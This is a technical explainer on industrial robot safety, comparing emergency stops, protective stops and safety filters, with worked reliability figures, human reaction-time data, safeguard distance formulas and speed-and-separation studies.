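# Safety filters and emergency stops in robots: how they work, how they fail and how to choose between them

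## Emergency stops, protective stops and safety filters: the basic terms

Safety systems keep a robot from injuring people or damaging itself or its surroundings when its control software makes an error. The two main types are stop functions, which halt the robot, and safety filters, which leave it running and change only the commands that would lead to harm.

A robot arm picks parts out of a bin and sets them on a tray. A learned policy, here a neural network trained on examples of the task, sends the arm motion commands many times a second. A part drops beside the tray, and a worker reaches in for it while the arm is swinging back.

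If the robot has only an emergency stop, it keeps working until somebody presses the red button. The arm then brakes, its motors lose power, and it stays off until someone resets the button and restarts it. A protective field is a zone monitored by a safety-rated sensor. The robot stops automatically when the worker's hand enters the zone, whether or not the robot was heading that way. A safety filter would check each command from the policy against the robot's position and speed and the position of the hand. It would let harmless commands through and replace a dangerous one with a slower or different motion, so the sorting could continue. To do this, the filter needs a measurement of the hand's position. If its only inputs are the robot's own joint angles, it can keep the arm from hitting the table but still let it hit the worker.

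### Where each one sits in the control chain

The nominal controller is the part of the software that does the robot's job. It may be a learned policy or a motion planner, and it has no safety guarantee of its own. Its commands go to the drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. A safety filter sits between the controller and the drives. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the filter as a mapping from the machine's present state and the desired command to the command the machine will actually carry out, which is as close to the desired one as safety permits. A stop function acts downstream of the filter, on the drives and brakes, and overrides the nominal controller's current command.

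| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person, by hand | A safeguard such as a laser scanner or light curtain | A check that runs on every command |
| Acts on | Motion, and then motor power | Motion; motor power often stays on | The command itself |
| How work resumes | Someone resets the device and then restarts the robot | Automatically, or after a manual reset | Often without any halt; commands pass unchanged again once they are safe |

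Emergency stops and protective stops have different rules for resuming. Someone who presses an emergency stop has seen a danger that the machine's designers may not have foreseen, so the machine should not decide when that danger is over. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, the stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. Protective stops are more routine. Under the definition in the robot safety standard ISO 10218, which the OPC Foundation reproduces in its robotics vocabulary, a protective stop keeps the program logic so that the robot can continue from where it stopped. Some manufacturers call this a "safeguard stop".

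Sensors can also control a robot's speed. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that work beside people, describes two sets of safety limits, normal and reduced, and a safety input that switches between them, so that an arm can run fast behind guarding and gently when someone is close. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from a person, given both their speeds, to stop before contact. Power and force limiting is designed on the assumption that contact will happen, and keeps the force, pressure or energy of that contact below the level that causes injury.

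A safety filter is meant to keep a robot inside its safe set, the collection of states from which the robot can still avoid harm, given stated limits on its actuators and on outside disturbances. Distance from an obstacle does not by itself determine whether a state is safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver could now prevent the crash. To keep the robot inside the set, many filters have a backup controller, a simple behaviour such as full braking that they can always fall back on. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the ideal filter as one that overrides only those commands that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set at the next step.

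Real safeguards fall short of that ideal. A stop when no one is in danger is a false stop, and a filter's change to a harmless command is an unnecessary override. Both waste time, and they can also reduce safety, because people who lose patience with a safeguard may try to bypass it.

### Safe states and the three stop categories

Every stop function is meant to bring the robot to a safe state, which the OPC Foundation defines as a "defined state of the robot which is free of hazards". For most factory arms, this means standing still with the power off. But a walking robot falls over if it loses power. Where cutting power is dangerous, designers aim instead for a minimal risk condition, the least dangerous state the machine can still reach.

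An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. Universal Robots' arms use it when a joint exceeds a safety limit or when the safety electronics detect a fault in themselves. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls it an uncontrolled stop, in which every joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. A motor without a brake stops less abruptly. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of the help pages for its motor drives, describes a drive that loses torque and coasts to rest over a time that depends on the physical properties of the load.

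A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it once the machine is still. The red button on a Universal Robots arm works this way, and the arm stays on its programmed path as it slows. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards, while the safety system checks that the arm does not drift. Universal Robots uses this stop when a light curtain or scanner detects a person, so that work can resume quickly.

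The simpler options give less control over the stop. Category 0 requires little more than cutting the power, so it suits a machine whose electronics may be faulty. Category 1 depends on the drives to brake properly, and category 2 depends on the monitoring for as long as the person stays within reach. European law normally requires machines to cut the energy supply after stopping. Where operation requires the power to stay on, the control system must monitor and maintain the stop.

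The word "category" has a second meaning that can confuse newcomers. "Category 3" on a data sheet describes the internal architecture of the safety circuit, typically two channels that check each other so that a single fault cannot disable the function. The stop categories listed above do not include a category 3.

### Measuring the reliability of a safety function

If a scanner detects a worker but a relay fails to cut the motor's power, the protective stop doesn't work. Engineers call this a dangerous failure and measure its likelihood as PFH, the probability of a dangerous failure of a safety function per hour. Two standards convert PFH into grades. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a, the least reliable, to e. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which range from 1 to 3 for machinery and from 1 to 4 in general industry.

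*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives SIL 2 and PL d the same PFH band, at least 10⁻⁷ but below 10⁻⁶, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. SIL 3 and PL e share the band of at least 10⁻⁸ but below 10⁻⁷, or less than one per ten million hours. A million hours is about 114 years for one robot, but among 1,000 robots running day and night, a safety function in the SIL 2 band would fail dangerously between once every six weeks and once every 14 months. In the SIL 3 band, the interval is between 14 months and about 11 years. Such a failure hurts someone only if a person needs the function before anyone finds the fault.

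The grade applies to the whole function, from sensor to motor, and the failure rates along the way add up. Lundteigen works through the example of a circular saw whose door switch must cut the power when the operator opens the door, which happens once a minute through a 16-hour working day. The switch contributes 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Two contactors, heavy-duty relays either of which can disconnect the motor, together contribute 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. The total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ is inside the SIL 2 band, but it leaves out the logic unit. Nearly all of the contactors' share comes from an assumption that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both at once. Adding a second component therefore helps a good deal, but a third contactor from the same batch in the same hot cabinet would add much less.

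The required grade depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the risk, and whether they could get out of the way. Universal Robots says hazardous robot applications require PL d, and the certification body TÜV Rheinland has certified the safety functions of the company's robot arms to that level.

PFH measures how often a function fails to do what its designers specified, but not whether they specified the right thing. A scanner can meet PL d while monitoring a zone that is too small. The standards address mistakes in specification and software separately, through rules for development, testing and documentation. Safety filters are particularly vulnerable to such mistakes because they rely on a model of how the robot moves, and a guarantee based on that model no longer holds when the real robot behaves too differently from it.

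### Why learned controllers make the choice pressing

Even a conventional robot can surprise the people around it. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that robot programs often contain movements so rare that workers do not expect them. Still, an engineer can read such a program, list its movements and place the guards accordingly.

A learned policy has no such list. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a controller is hard to specify, test and approve in the usual way. Its behavior depends largely on its training data, where dangerous edge cases are rare and expensive to collect. The network's inner workings are hard to interpret, and conditions after deployment can drift from those in the data. Many of these robots also work in open environments, the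 survey's term for places such as streets where no designer can write down every situation in advance. Testing does not solve these problems, because the cases that matter are rare. For automated driving, Hess and colleagues cite estimates that a convincing test would take hundreds of millions of miles.

A retrained network is in effect a new controller, and evidence about the old one may not carry over. This is the strongest practical reason for putting safety in a separate component. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying a filter gets no harder as the nominal controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. They also caution that while a filter should raise confidence in a system, its builders still need some confidence in the nominal controller.

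European law similarly forbids a control system with self-evolving behaviour from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine, even while it is learning, may change settings where doing so could create a hazard.

A stop button, like a filter, works with any kind of software, so this is no reason to prefer the filter. The two differ in how much an engineer has to know. A protective field requires a sensor that detects people reliably and a sound figure for how fast the machine stops. A filter also requires a model of how the robot will respond to each command and some bound on what the surroundings may do, but it keeps the robot working. Either design needs an assurance argument, which is the reasoning and evidence that the system as a whole is acceptably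 safe.

### Two lineages

Stop functions come from machinery safety, a field that also covers guards and interlocked doors. The European norm EN 954-1 of 1996 became the basis of ISO 13849 in 1999, and IEC 62061 followed in the 2000s as the machinery version of a general standard for electronic safety systems. The emergency stop has its own standard, ISO 13850, which according to Schneider Electric replaced an older European one, EN 418. ISO 10218-1, the standard for robot makers, received its first major revision since 2011 in February 2025. The revision raised the number of named safety functions from four to 15.

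Safety filters come from control theory, and some of their best-known uses are on machines that cannot stop. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system that the US Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to explain runtime assurance, their term for a supervisor that monitors a primary controller, human or artificial, and intervenes when necessary. One form, the Simplex architecture, switches from the primary controller to a simpler, trusted one. Newer methods adjust the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, and they spread as computers became fast enough to predict a machine's motion while it moves. Hsu and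 colleagues grouped these methods under the name "safety filter".

Research on safety filters has only begun to connect with industrial safety practice. Hess and colleagues found that earlier surveys of safety filters covered the algorithms thoroughly but didn't explain how a filter would fit into the functional safety standards used to certify industrial machines.

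## How an emergency stop works and where it fails

An emergency stop is a chain of parts that runs from a red button to the robot's motors. Engineers divide it into detection (the button and its contacts), evaluation (a controller that decides whether to stop) and reaction (the switches that cut the power). In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply this division to a worked example of a category 0 stop that their employer, Siemens, publishes for one of its safety controllers.

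### From the button to the motors

An emergency stop button has two separate electrical contacts that are normally closed, meaning that current flows through them until someone presses the button. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot too. An input module reads each contact on its own channel and compares the two. If one contact opens and the other stays closed, one of the channels has failed.

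The safety controller is an industrial computer that keeps testing itself for faults. When a contact opens in either channel, the controller switches off the current that holds two contactors closed. These are wired in series in the motors' supply line, so if the contacts of one have welded together, the other still stops the robot. The controller also checks that both have opened, and if one hasn't, it blocks a restart until someone has fixed the fault.

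The stop then latches, so the controller won't accept a new start command until someone releases the button, usually by twisting it, and operates a separate reset. Designers try to place the reset where anyone using it can see the danger zone, because the person who caused the emergency may still be inside.

### What redundancy and self-tests catch

In *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Wen and Tan describe how they built the first two parts of such a chain with the vehicle maker Volvo Group. The chain is meant for driverless vehicles in confined areas. Two processors of different design share one chip. Each independently reads the button and determines whether to stop, and the two run different code, so one design mistake is less likely to disable both.

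If one channel's processor fails, the other channel can still trigger a stop. But people rarely press an emergency stop, so a failed channel could go unnoticed for months, until the second one failed as well. Self-tests are meant to find the first fault before that happens. In the Chalmers design, each channel sends the other a status message every 5 milliseconds, and a disagreement that lasts 30 milliseconds counts as a fault. Each channel also compares two copies of its working data every millisecond and checks its stored program against a known signature. If a channel's program hangs for 50 milliseconds, a watchdog timer restarts it.

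Wen and Tan tested the cross-checks by unplugging inputs on one channel and by injecting software faults. The other channel detected the mismatch in every case and went into its error state. After a reset, the channel must repeat its start-up checks before it can run again.

Comparing the two channels doesn't reveal a fault that affects both in the same way. For example, a disturbance on a shared power supply could make both processors produce the same wrong result. ISO 13849 addresses shared causes with a checklist, on which a design must score at least 65 points. Wen and Tan gave their design 80, but 25 of those points are for resistance to electromagnetic interference, which they did not test on the prototype. Without those points, the design would score 55, below the minimum.

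The prototype's outputs also light indicator lamps instead of switching motors. It has no final stage that combines the two channels and no way to read back whether an output has switched. The thesis's rating of PL d is therefore best read as an estimate for the logic only. The Siemens example uses two monitored contactors to guard against a failure in the last switch.

### One dangerous failure in 15,500 years

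The Siemens figures, as Ding and colleagues quote them, add up as follows.

| Part of the chain | PFH | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: button with two contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Evaluation: input module, controller, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Reaction: two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| Whole chain | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

The total qualifies for PL e, the highest grade. It equals one dangerous failure per 136 million hours, or about 15,500 years of continuous running. A factory with 1,000 such robots could expect one roughly every 15 years. The rate holds only while the parts are within their rated life, and no single chain would last 15,500 years because contactors wear with every switching cycle.

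The figure also depends on the calculation method. Under IEC 62061, the same example comes to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 9,200 years. Most of the difference comes from the contactors, which contribute five times as much in that calculation. Both totals meet the top grade for machinery, and the gap between them hardly matters for most purposes because the table doesn't include the weakest part of an emergency stop.

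Even if a dangerous fault could stay hidden for a whole year, the chance that the chain had already failed at any given press would be no more than about 1 in 15,500. If the people nearby failed to press the button in time in one emergency out of a hundred, late or missed presses would leave the robot moving about 150 times as often as hardware faults would. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, but experiments on how people respond to robots give little reason to think it is too high.

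### Noticing, deciding and reaching

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the human response into perceiving the movement, deciding to act and moving the hand. An arm at distance *d* that approaches a person at speed *v* reaches them after *d*/*v* seconds, so the person must complete all three steps before then. The person can fail by responding too late, or by judging a dangerous movement harmless and never pressing the stop button.

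In a pilot experiment, nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and hit a palm button whenever it ran past its expected end point. They took about 0.40 seconds to respond when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds when it moved at 45, because the faster overrun was easier to see. These times are close to best-case because the men knew that errors would come, had practised, and had nothing else to do.

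Helander and colleagues also cite a Japanese experiment from 1984 with a nastier surprise. Subjects pressed a button to make a robot rise, and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, and the mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds. An arm working at 1 metre per second, faster than in any of these trials, would travel this far in the times they measured:

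| Situation | Time | Travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarned, watching for an error | 0.25–0.40 s | 25–40 cm |
| Surprised, average response | 0.53 s | 53 cm |
| Surprised, slow response (mean plus two standard deviations) | 1.42 s | 142 cm |

The arm then needs more distance to brake. Even a slow robot can reach someone before it is stopped. Standards in the 1980s allowed a robot to move at up to 25 centimetres per second while someone taught it movements at close range. At that speed an arm covers 36 centimetres in 1.42 seconds, and the programmer's face may be only 20 to 30 centimetres away. The Japanese researchers recommended a limit of 14 centimetres per second.

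The position of a stop button on a hand-held control has little effect on how quickly a person can reach it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed 12 men as they moved a hand from a touch pad to a stop button on a teach pendant, the portable control unit for programming a robot. The average time ranged from 0.11 seconds for a one-inch button on the front to 0.17 seconds for a half-inch button on the left side. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel about 6 centimetres in the extra 0.06 seconds.

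Reaching for a button further off takes longer. Helander and colleagues model the hand's movement with Fitts' law, a standard formula in which the time grows with the logarithm of the distance divided by the size of the target:

*T* = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

Here *D* is the distance to the button, *S* is its size, and *I* is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a 4-centimetre button 30 centimetres away, the logarithm is 3, so reaching it takes between 0.21 and 0.36 seconds. The formula doesn't cover walking. Safety engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when they position light curtains. At that speed, walking to a button 3 metres away takes nearly two seconds, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels almost 2 metres in that time.

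Ordinary working conditions slow people's reactions even more. *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) found that a robot travelled further before the person reacted when they had a demanding task, the light was very dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. More light made no difference above 100 lux.

Whether someone presses the emergency stop depends partly on the consequences they face for pressing it. Helander and colleagues treat the decision as signal detection, in which a person sets a threshold for calling a movement dangerous. Raising the threshold reduces needless stops but makes missed emergencies more likely. The threshold is likely to rise if managers pressure workers to keep the line moving, or if a restart is slow and awkward.

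A learned policy probably makes it harder to judge whether a movement is an error. The men in the pilot experiment knew where the arm should turn back, so they could tell that any movement beyond that point was wrong. When an arm picks a new path for every part, an onlooker has no such reference, and an odd-looking swing may be normal.

### Why the standard makes it a backup

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the function and classes it as complementary to other protective measures (ISO, 2015). An earlier edition more bluntly ruled out using an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguarding and described it as a backup for when something else fails (ISO, 1996). This is because people react more slowly than automatic safeguards and can be distracted. The light curtain that Ding and colleagues use as the main safeguard in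 their test cell detects an intrusion in 11 milliseconds, during which an arm at 1 metre per second moves about a centimetre. Even a perfectly reliable button leaves the robot running until a person has seen the danger, and by then the person may already be hurt.

A stop button therefore cannot make up for a missing guard, however high its performance level. A PL e emergency stop on an unguarded arm will very likely work when pressed, but its rating does not make anyone more likely to press it.

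A collar around an emergency stop button prevents accidental presses, but it can also obstruct someone trying to press the button quickly. Under European Commission guidance, a collar must not make the button harder to reach, and a full collar is in principle unacceptable, although a manufacturer may show by testing that a particular one is suitable.

### Wireless stops and lost signals

Someone across the hall can't quickly reach a fixed button, and a mobile robot can carry its own button out of reach. A wireless stop that a person holds or wears solves both problems. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes a wearable system from IDEC, a Japanese maker of safety switches, that can stop machines remotely. However, someone restarting a machine remotely may not see a colleague working in a blind spot. IDEC's system keeps the machine stopped until someone resets it by hand.

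A designer has to decide what a robot does when its radio link drops out. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that, in early testing, drove out of range just before the stop command arrived. Its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. The researchers added a watchdog that halts the motors unless fresh messages keep arriving. They also made the motors idle by default, so that the robot moved only while the operator held a button down and stopped if the operator panicked and let go.

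The general solution is to treat a lost signal as a press of the stop button, just as a wired circuit treats a broken wire. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a handheld stop for a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot, built from less than 90 euros' worth of parts. The stop transmits over three radio protocols in parallel, and the robot cuts motor power if none of them delivers a message for 300 milliseconds. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot can travel 45 centimetres before the cut. Commands arrive sooner while the link is up. In 1,000 trials for each of five conditions, the average delay ranged from 8 milliseconds in clear view to 249 milliseconds when only the slow, long-range radio was working, and the longest single delay was 268 milliseconds.

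Industrial networks can also be fast enough, at least in good conditions. Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, sent an emergency stop signal through a private 5G network to a controller and back to the machine. The signal took 66.8 milliseconds on average and at most 113.5. Adding up the longest delay seen on each segment gave 149.6 milliseconds, in which a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 30 centimetres. The equipment was stationary and in clear view of an antenna about 7 metres away, and delays could be longer for a robot moving among steel racks.

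The hardest case is when an operator walks from one radio cell into the next. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin et al., 2024) measured how long a portable button needs to reconnect. It took about half a second with a strong signal. With the weakest usable signal, it took nearly three seconds on average and almost six at worst. During that gap, a press does not reach the machine. If the watchdog's limit is shorter than the gap, the machine halts whenever the operator changes cells, even if no one is in danger. A longer limit avoids those false stops, but a press during the gap may go unanswered until the limit runs out. The paper suggests fitting two radios in one device, so that the second can connect before the first disconnects.

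Workers can also mistake an inactive portable stop for an active one. ISO's 1996 edition warned about this confusion where workers can disconnect a pendant. A red button that is unplugged or paired with a different robot looks just like one that works, and a worker may discover the difference only in an emergency.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

An emergency stop isn't limited to hazards its designer anticipated, whereas a protective field covers only the zone its designer drew and a safety filter covers only the dangers in its model. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide to the standard, describes the stop's purpose as averting emergencies that arise from people's behaviour or from an unexpected hazardous event. A worker who smells burning insulation or sees a sleeve caught in the gripper can stop the robot even if no risk assessment mentioned either danger. The chain behind the button needs no information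 about the robot's task.

An emergency stop only helps if someone is there to see the danger and if stopping the robot makes things safer. ISO 13850 exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. It is harder to write a standard that ensures someone is there, because people have less reason to stand beside a robot and watch it as it gets better at working on its own.

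## How protective fields and separation monitoring work

Unlike an emergency stop, a protective field doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger. An engineer has to set the edge of the field beforehand, based on how fast people move and how long the machine takes to stop.

### Light curtains and laser scanners

A light curtain has two posts, one on each side of an opening. One post sends parallel infrared beams to the other. When something blocks a beam, the curtain switches off its safety outputs and the controller stops the machine. The spacing of the beams determines the resolution, which is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A resolution of 14 millimetres is fine enough to detect a finger, and 30 millimetres is enough for a hand.

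A safety laser scanner covers an area of floor instead of an opening. *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), from the German sensor maker SICK, explains how it works. The scanner sends out a pulse of light and times its return, which takes 20 billionths of a second for an object 3 metres away. A rotating mirror sweeps the beam through a flat plane, so the scanner builds up an outline of everything at that height. An engineer draws the protective field on this outline in software, and it can have almost any shape.

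A safety function that includes a scanner can reach a reliability rating of at most PL d or SIL 2, while one that includes a Type 4 light curtain, the highest class, can reach the higher PL e.

Dust and welding sparks also reflect a scanner's light, so by default the scanner must detect an object on two successive turns of its mirror before it triggers a stop. Engineers can raise that number in dirty surroundings, but each extra turn delays the response. If a turn takes 40 milliseconds, requiring four detections instead of two adds 80 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 13 centimetres in that time. The field has to grow by at least that much, and more passers-by will trigger a larger field.

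### How far away a safeguard must be

A safeguard has to be far enough from the machine that nobody can reach the danger before it stops. The rule for this distance comes from ISO 13855, a standard that SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* traces back to a European norm of 1998. Its familiar form is:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *S* is the minimum distance from the detection zone to the hazard, and *K* is the speed at which a person approaches. *T* is the total time from detection to standstill, including the delays in the sensor, the controller and the brakes. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the safeguard before the sensor responds.

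Ding and colleagues apply the rule to the light curtain in their test cell. They use 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a hand, and they calculate *C* as 8 × (*d* − 14), where *d* is the curtain's resolution in millimetres. For a fixed machine that stops in 0.3 seconds behind a 30-millimetre curtain, *C* is 8 × 16, or 128 millimetres. The distance is then:

1,600 mm/s × 0.3 s + 128 mm = 608 mm

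The hand speed would give 728 millimetres. Under the 2010 edition of the standard, designers calculate with the hand speed first and may recalculate with the walking speed if the result exceeds 500 millimetres.

The required distance depends most on the stopping time. If worn brakes lengthen it from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the required distance rises to 768 millimetres. A curtain mounted at 608 millimetres is then 160 millimetres too close to the hazard, even though it still detects every hand and stops the machine.

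A third edition, published in November 2024, replaced the 2010 edition (ISO, 2024). A preview from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2025) shows that the new edition keeps approach speed and response time but replaces the single allowance *C* with a reaching distance and a set of supplemental distances. The reaching distance depends on whether someone could reach over, through or under the detection zone.

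According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the calculation must now also include any movement of the danger point towards the person after the safeguard has triggered. If a robot arm swings another 20 centimetres towards the curtain while it brakes, the minimum distance rises from 608 to 808 millimetres. The humanoid in Ding and colleagues' cell can even walk into its own light curtain. The 608 millimetre figure is therefore a starting point, suitable for a machine whose dangerous part stays in place and a curtain that nobody can reach around.

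The distance also accounts only for people reaching in. The standard does not cover objects that fly out, such as a part that slips from a gripper, because a light curtain cannot stop them.

### Restarting, and fields that change with speed

A light curtain detects a person only while they are crossing its beams, so the beams are clear again once the person has walked through and is standing next to the machine. Ding and colleagues therefore keep the robot stopped until an operator clears the intrusion and acknowledges it on a control panel. A scanner that covers the whole danger area still detects the person inside, so the robot can safely restart automatically once the field is empty.

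Mobile robots rely on this kind of restart, since a delivery robot in a busy corridor would otherwise need somebody to reset it after every stop. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, from a manual by the Danish mobile robot maker MiR, describes a typical arrangement in which the robot stops when its scanners detect an obstacle in the active field and drives on once the field has been clear for at least two seconds.

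The protective field moves with the robot, which switches between several predefined fields as it drives. Sensors on the motors measure its speed, and the robot uses a larger field when it drives faster. The fields bend into turns and are larger when the robot carries a load. They have to grow quickly with speed because braking distance rises with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The fields must also cover the distance the robot travels before the brakes engage.

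Many vehicles also have a warning field outside the protective one. If someone enters the warning field, the vehicle slows down and switches to a smaller protective field, so it often doesn't need to stop. According to SICK, before scanners, driverless vehicles relied on contact strips along their bumpers and had to move slowly so they could stop after touching someone.

ISO 13855 now partly covers these machines. Its 2024 edition added a way to calculate a changing separation distance for mobile machinery when the direction of a person's approach is unknown.

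### Speed and separation monitoring, term by term

Speed and separation monitoring applies the same reasoning to the gap between a robot and a person who share a space. The formula for the required gap first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved it into a normative annex, which makes it part of the standard's requirements. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as:

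*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

The table shows the formula applied to a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres in this example.

| Term | Meaning | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m | 0.28 m |
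| *Sr* | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| *Ss* | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.009 m |
| *C* + *Zd* + *Zr* | Reach past the sensor, plus errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| *Sp* | Required separation | 1.09 m | 0.51 m |

At 1 metre per second, the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds, which is more than half of the required distance. Slowing the robot reduces that distance mainly because the robot stops sooner, giving the person less time to approach.

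Slowing the robot reduces the separation distance the formula gives, but even as the speed approaches zero, 0.36 metres remain, made up of the margins and the person's movement during the reaction time. A robot that hands parts to somebody can't keep that distance, so it needs another form of protection at closer range, such as power and force limiting.

The result also depends heavily on the walking speed an engineer assumes. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second instead of the usual 1.6 because its workspace is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the required distance is about 0.35 metres at the slower speed and 0.53 metres at the usual one. The shorter distance may suit people who stand at a bench and reach in, but it would be too short for someone who walks up from across the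 room.

### A test with a mannequin

*A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes tests of an early version of the formula at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two laser scanners monitored the floor around a robot that hung from an overhead rail. The robot ran back and forth over about 2 metres while the researchers pushed a mannequin on wheels towards it. A separate set of cameras recorded the positions of both, providing an independent check on the monitoring system.

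For a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, the calculation gave a required separation of 2.15 metres. The robot's movement accounted for only 0.23 metres of this. The person's movement accounted for 1.02 metres, because the researchers assumed a speed of 2 metres per second and their unoptimised system took 0.41 seconds to react. The remaining 0.9 metres allowed for the person's size and errors in the measured position.

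The researchers then replaced the assumed speeds with measured ones. At 0.5 and 1 metre per second, the robot stopped before the gap fell below the limit of 1.15 metres between the centres of the robot's gripper and the mannequin. At 2 metres per second, it was still moving when it reached the limit. Szabo and colleagues suggested that errors in the mannequin's position might have caused this. Another possible cause is an omission in their printed calculation, which includes the 0.9 metres for the person but not the 0.25 metres they allowed for the robot. The 1.15-metre limit includes both. If the software left out the same distance, it began every stop 25 centimetres too late.

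The proposed specification ignored the direction in which a person was moving, so a robot stayed stopped while someone walked away, until the gap was large enough again. This is safe but wastes time, and much of the later research has tried to reduce such delays.

### Two attempts to shrink the zone

Engineers usually size a protective field for the worst case, without knowing where people walk. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) tried to fit the field more closely to people's movements. The team, from Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, mounted a depth camera in each of two working factory cells and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from those only passing by.

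The researchers then replayed the recorded paths against several field sizes and counted the stops each would have caused. A smaller field causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The method is to choose the size that loses the least time overall.

In one cell, the recommended safety distance was 1.435 metres instead of 1.744, a reduction of about 17%. With the reaction time, braking and margins in the worked example above, a reduction of that size would lower the robot's top speed from about 1.7 to 1.4 metres per second. Even so, productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

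The smaller field still met the separation requirement. The camera had no control over the robot, and a safety engineer had to review every proposal, so a tracking error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not switch off the scanner. The 9% gain is less certain because it comes from only two cells. Confidentiality agreements kept the underlying data private, so outsiders can't tell how much output normally varied from week to week. The team also couldn't recruit any more companies, partly because changing an approved field means repeating the risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell goes into service.

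In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let the stop zone change while the robot worked. Their employer, the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka, ran a two-armed robot without fences on a line where it soldered cables to electric motors. In the dynamic version of the zone, a sphere surrounds each link of the arms. The system uses the separation formula to update the spheres ten times a second, expanding them as the links speed up and shrinking them as the links slow down.

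To compare safeguards, the researchers recorded laser scans and robot movements while the line made ten motors with workers nearby. They then replayed the recording on a computer and calculated how much time each safeguard would have added, compared with a robot that never slowed or stopped for anyone.

| Safeguard | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Stop for any laser return within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |
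| Dynamic stop zone that follows the arms | 11% |
| Fixed stop zone and outer slow-down zone, monitored by a neural network | 9% |

A motor takes 159 seconds without interruptions, so the dynamic zone adds roughly 17 seconds and the simple fixed margin about 37. The dynamic zone did slightly worse than the two fixed zones in this small cell, but Kim and colleagues expect it to be more useful for robots with a long reach, where a fixed zone would have to cover a lot of mostly empty space.

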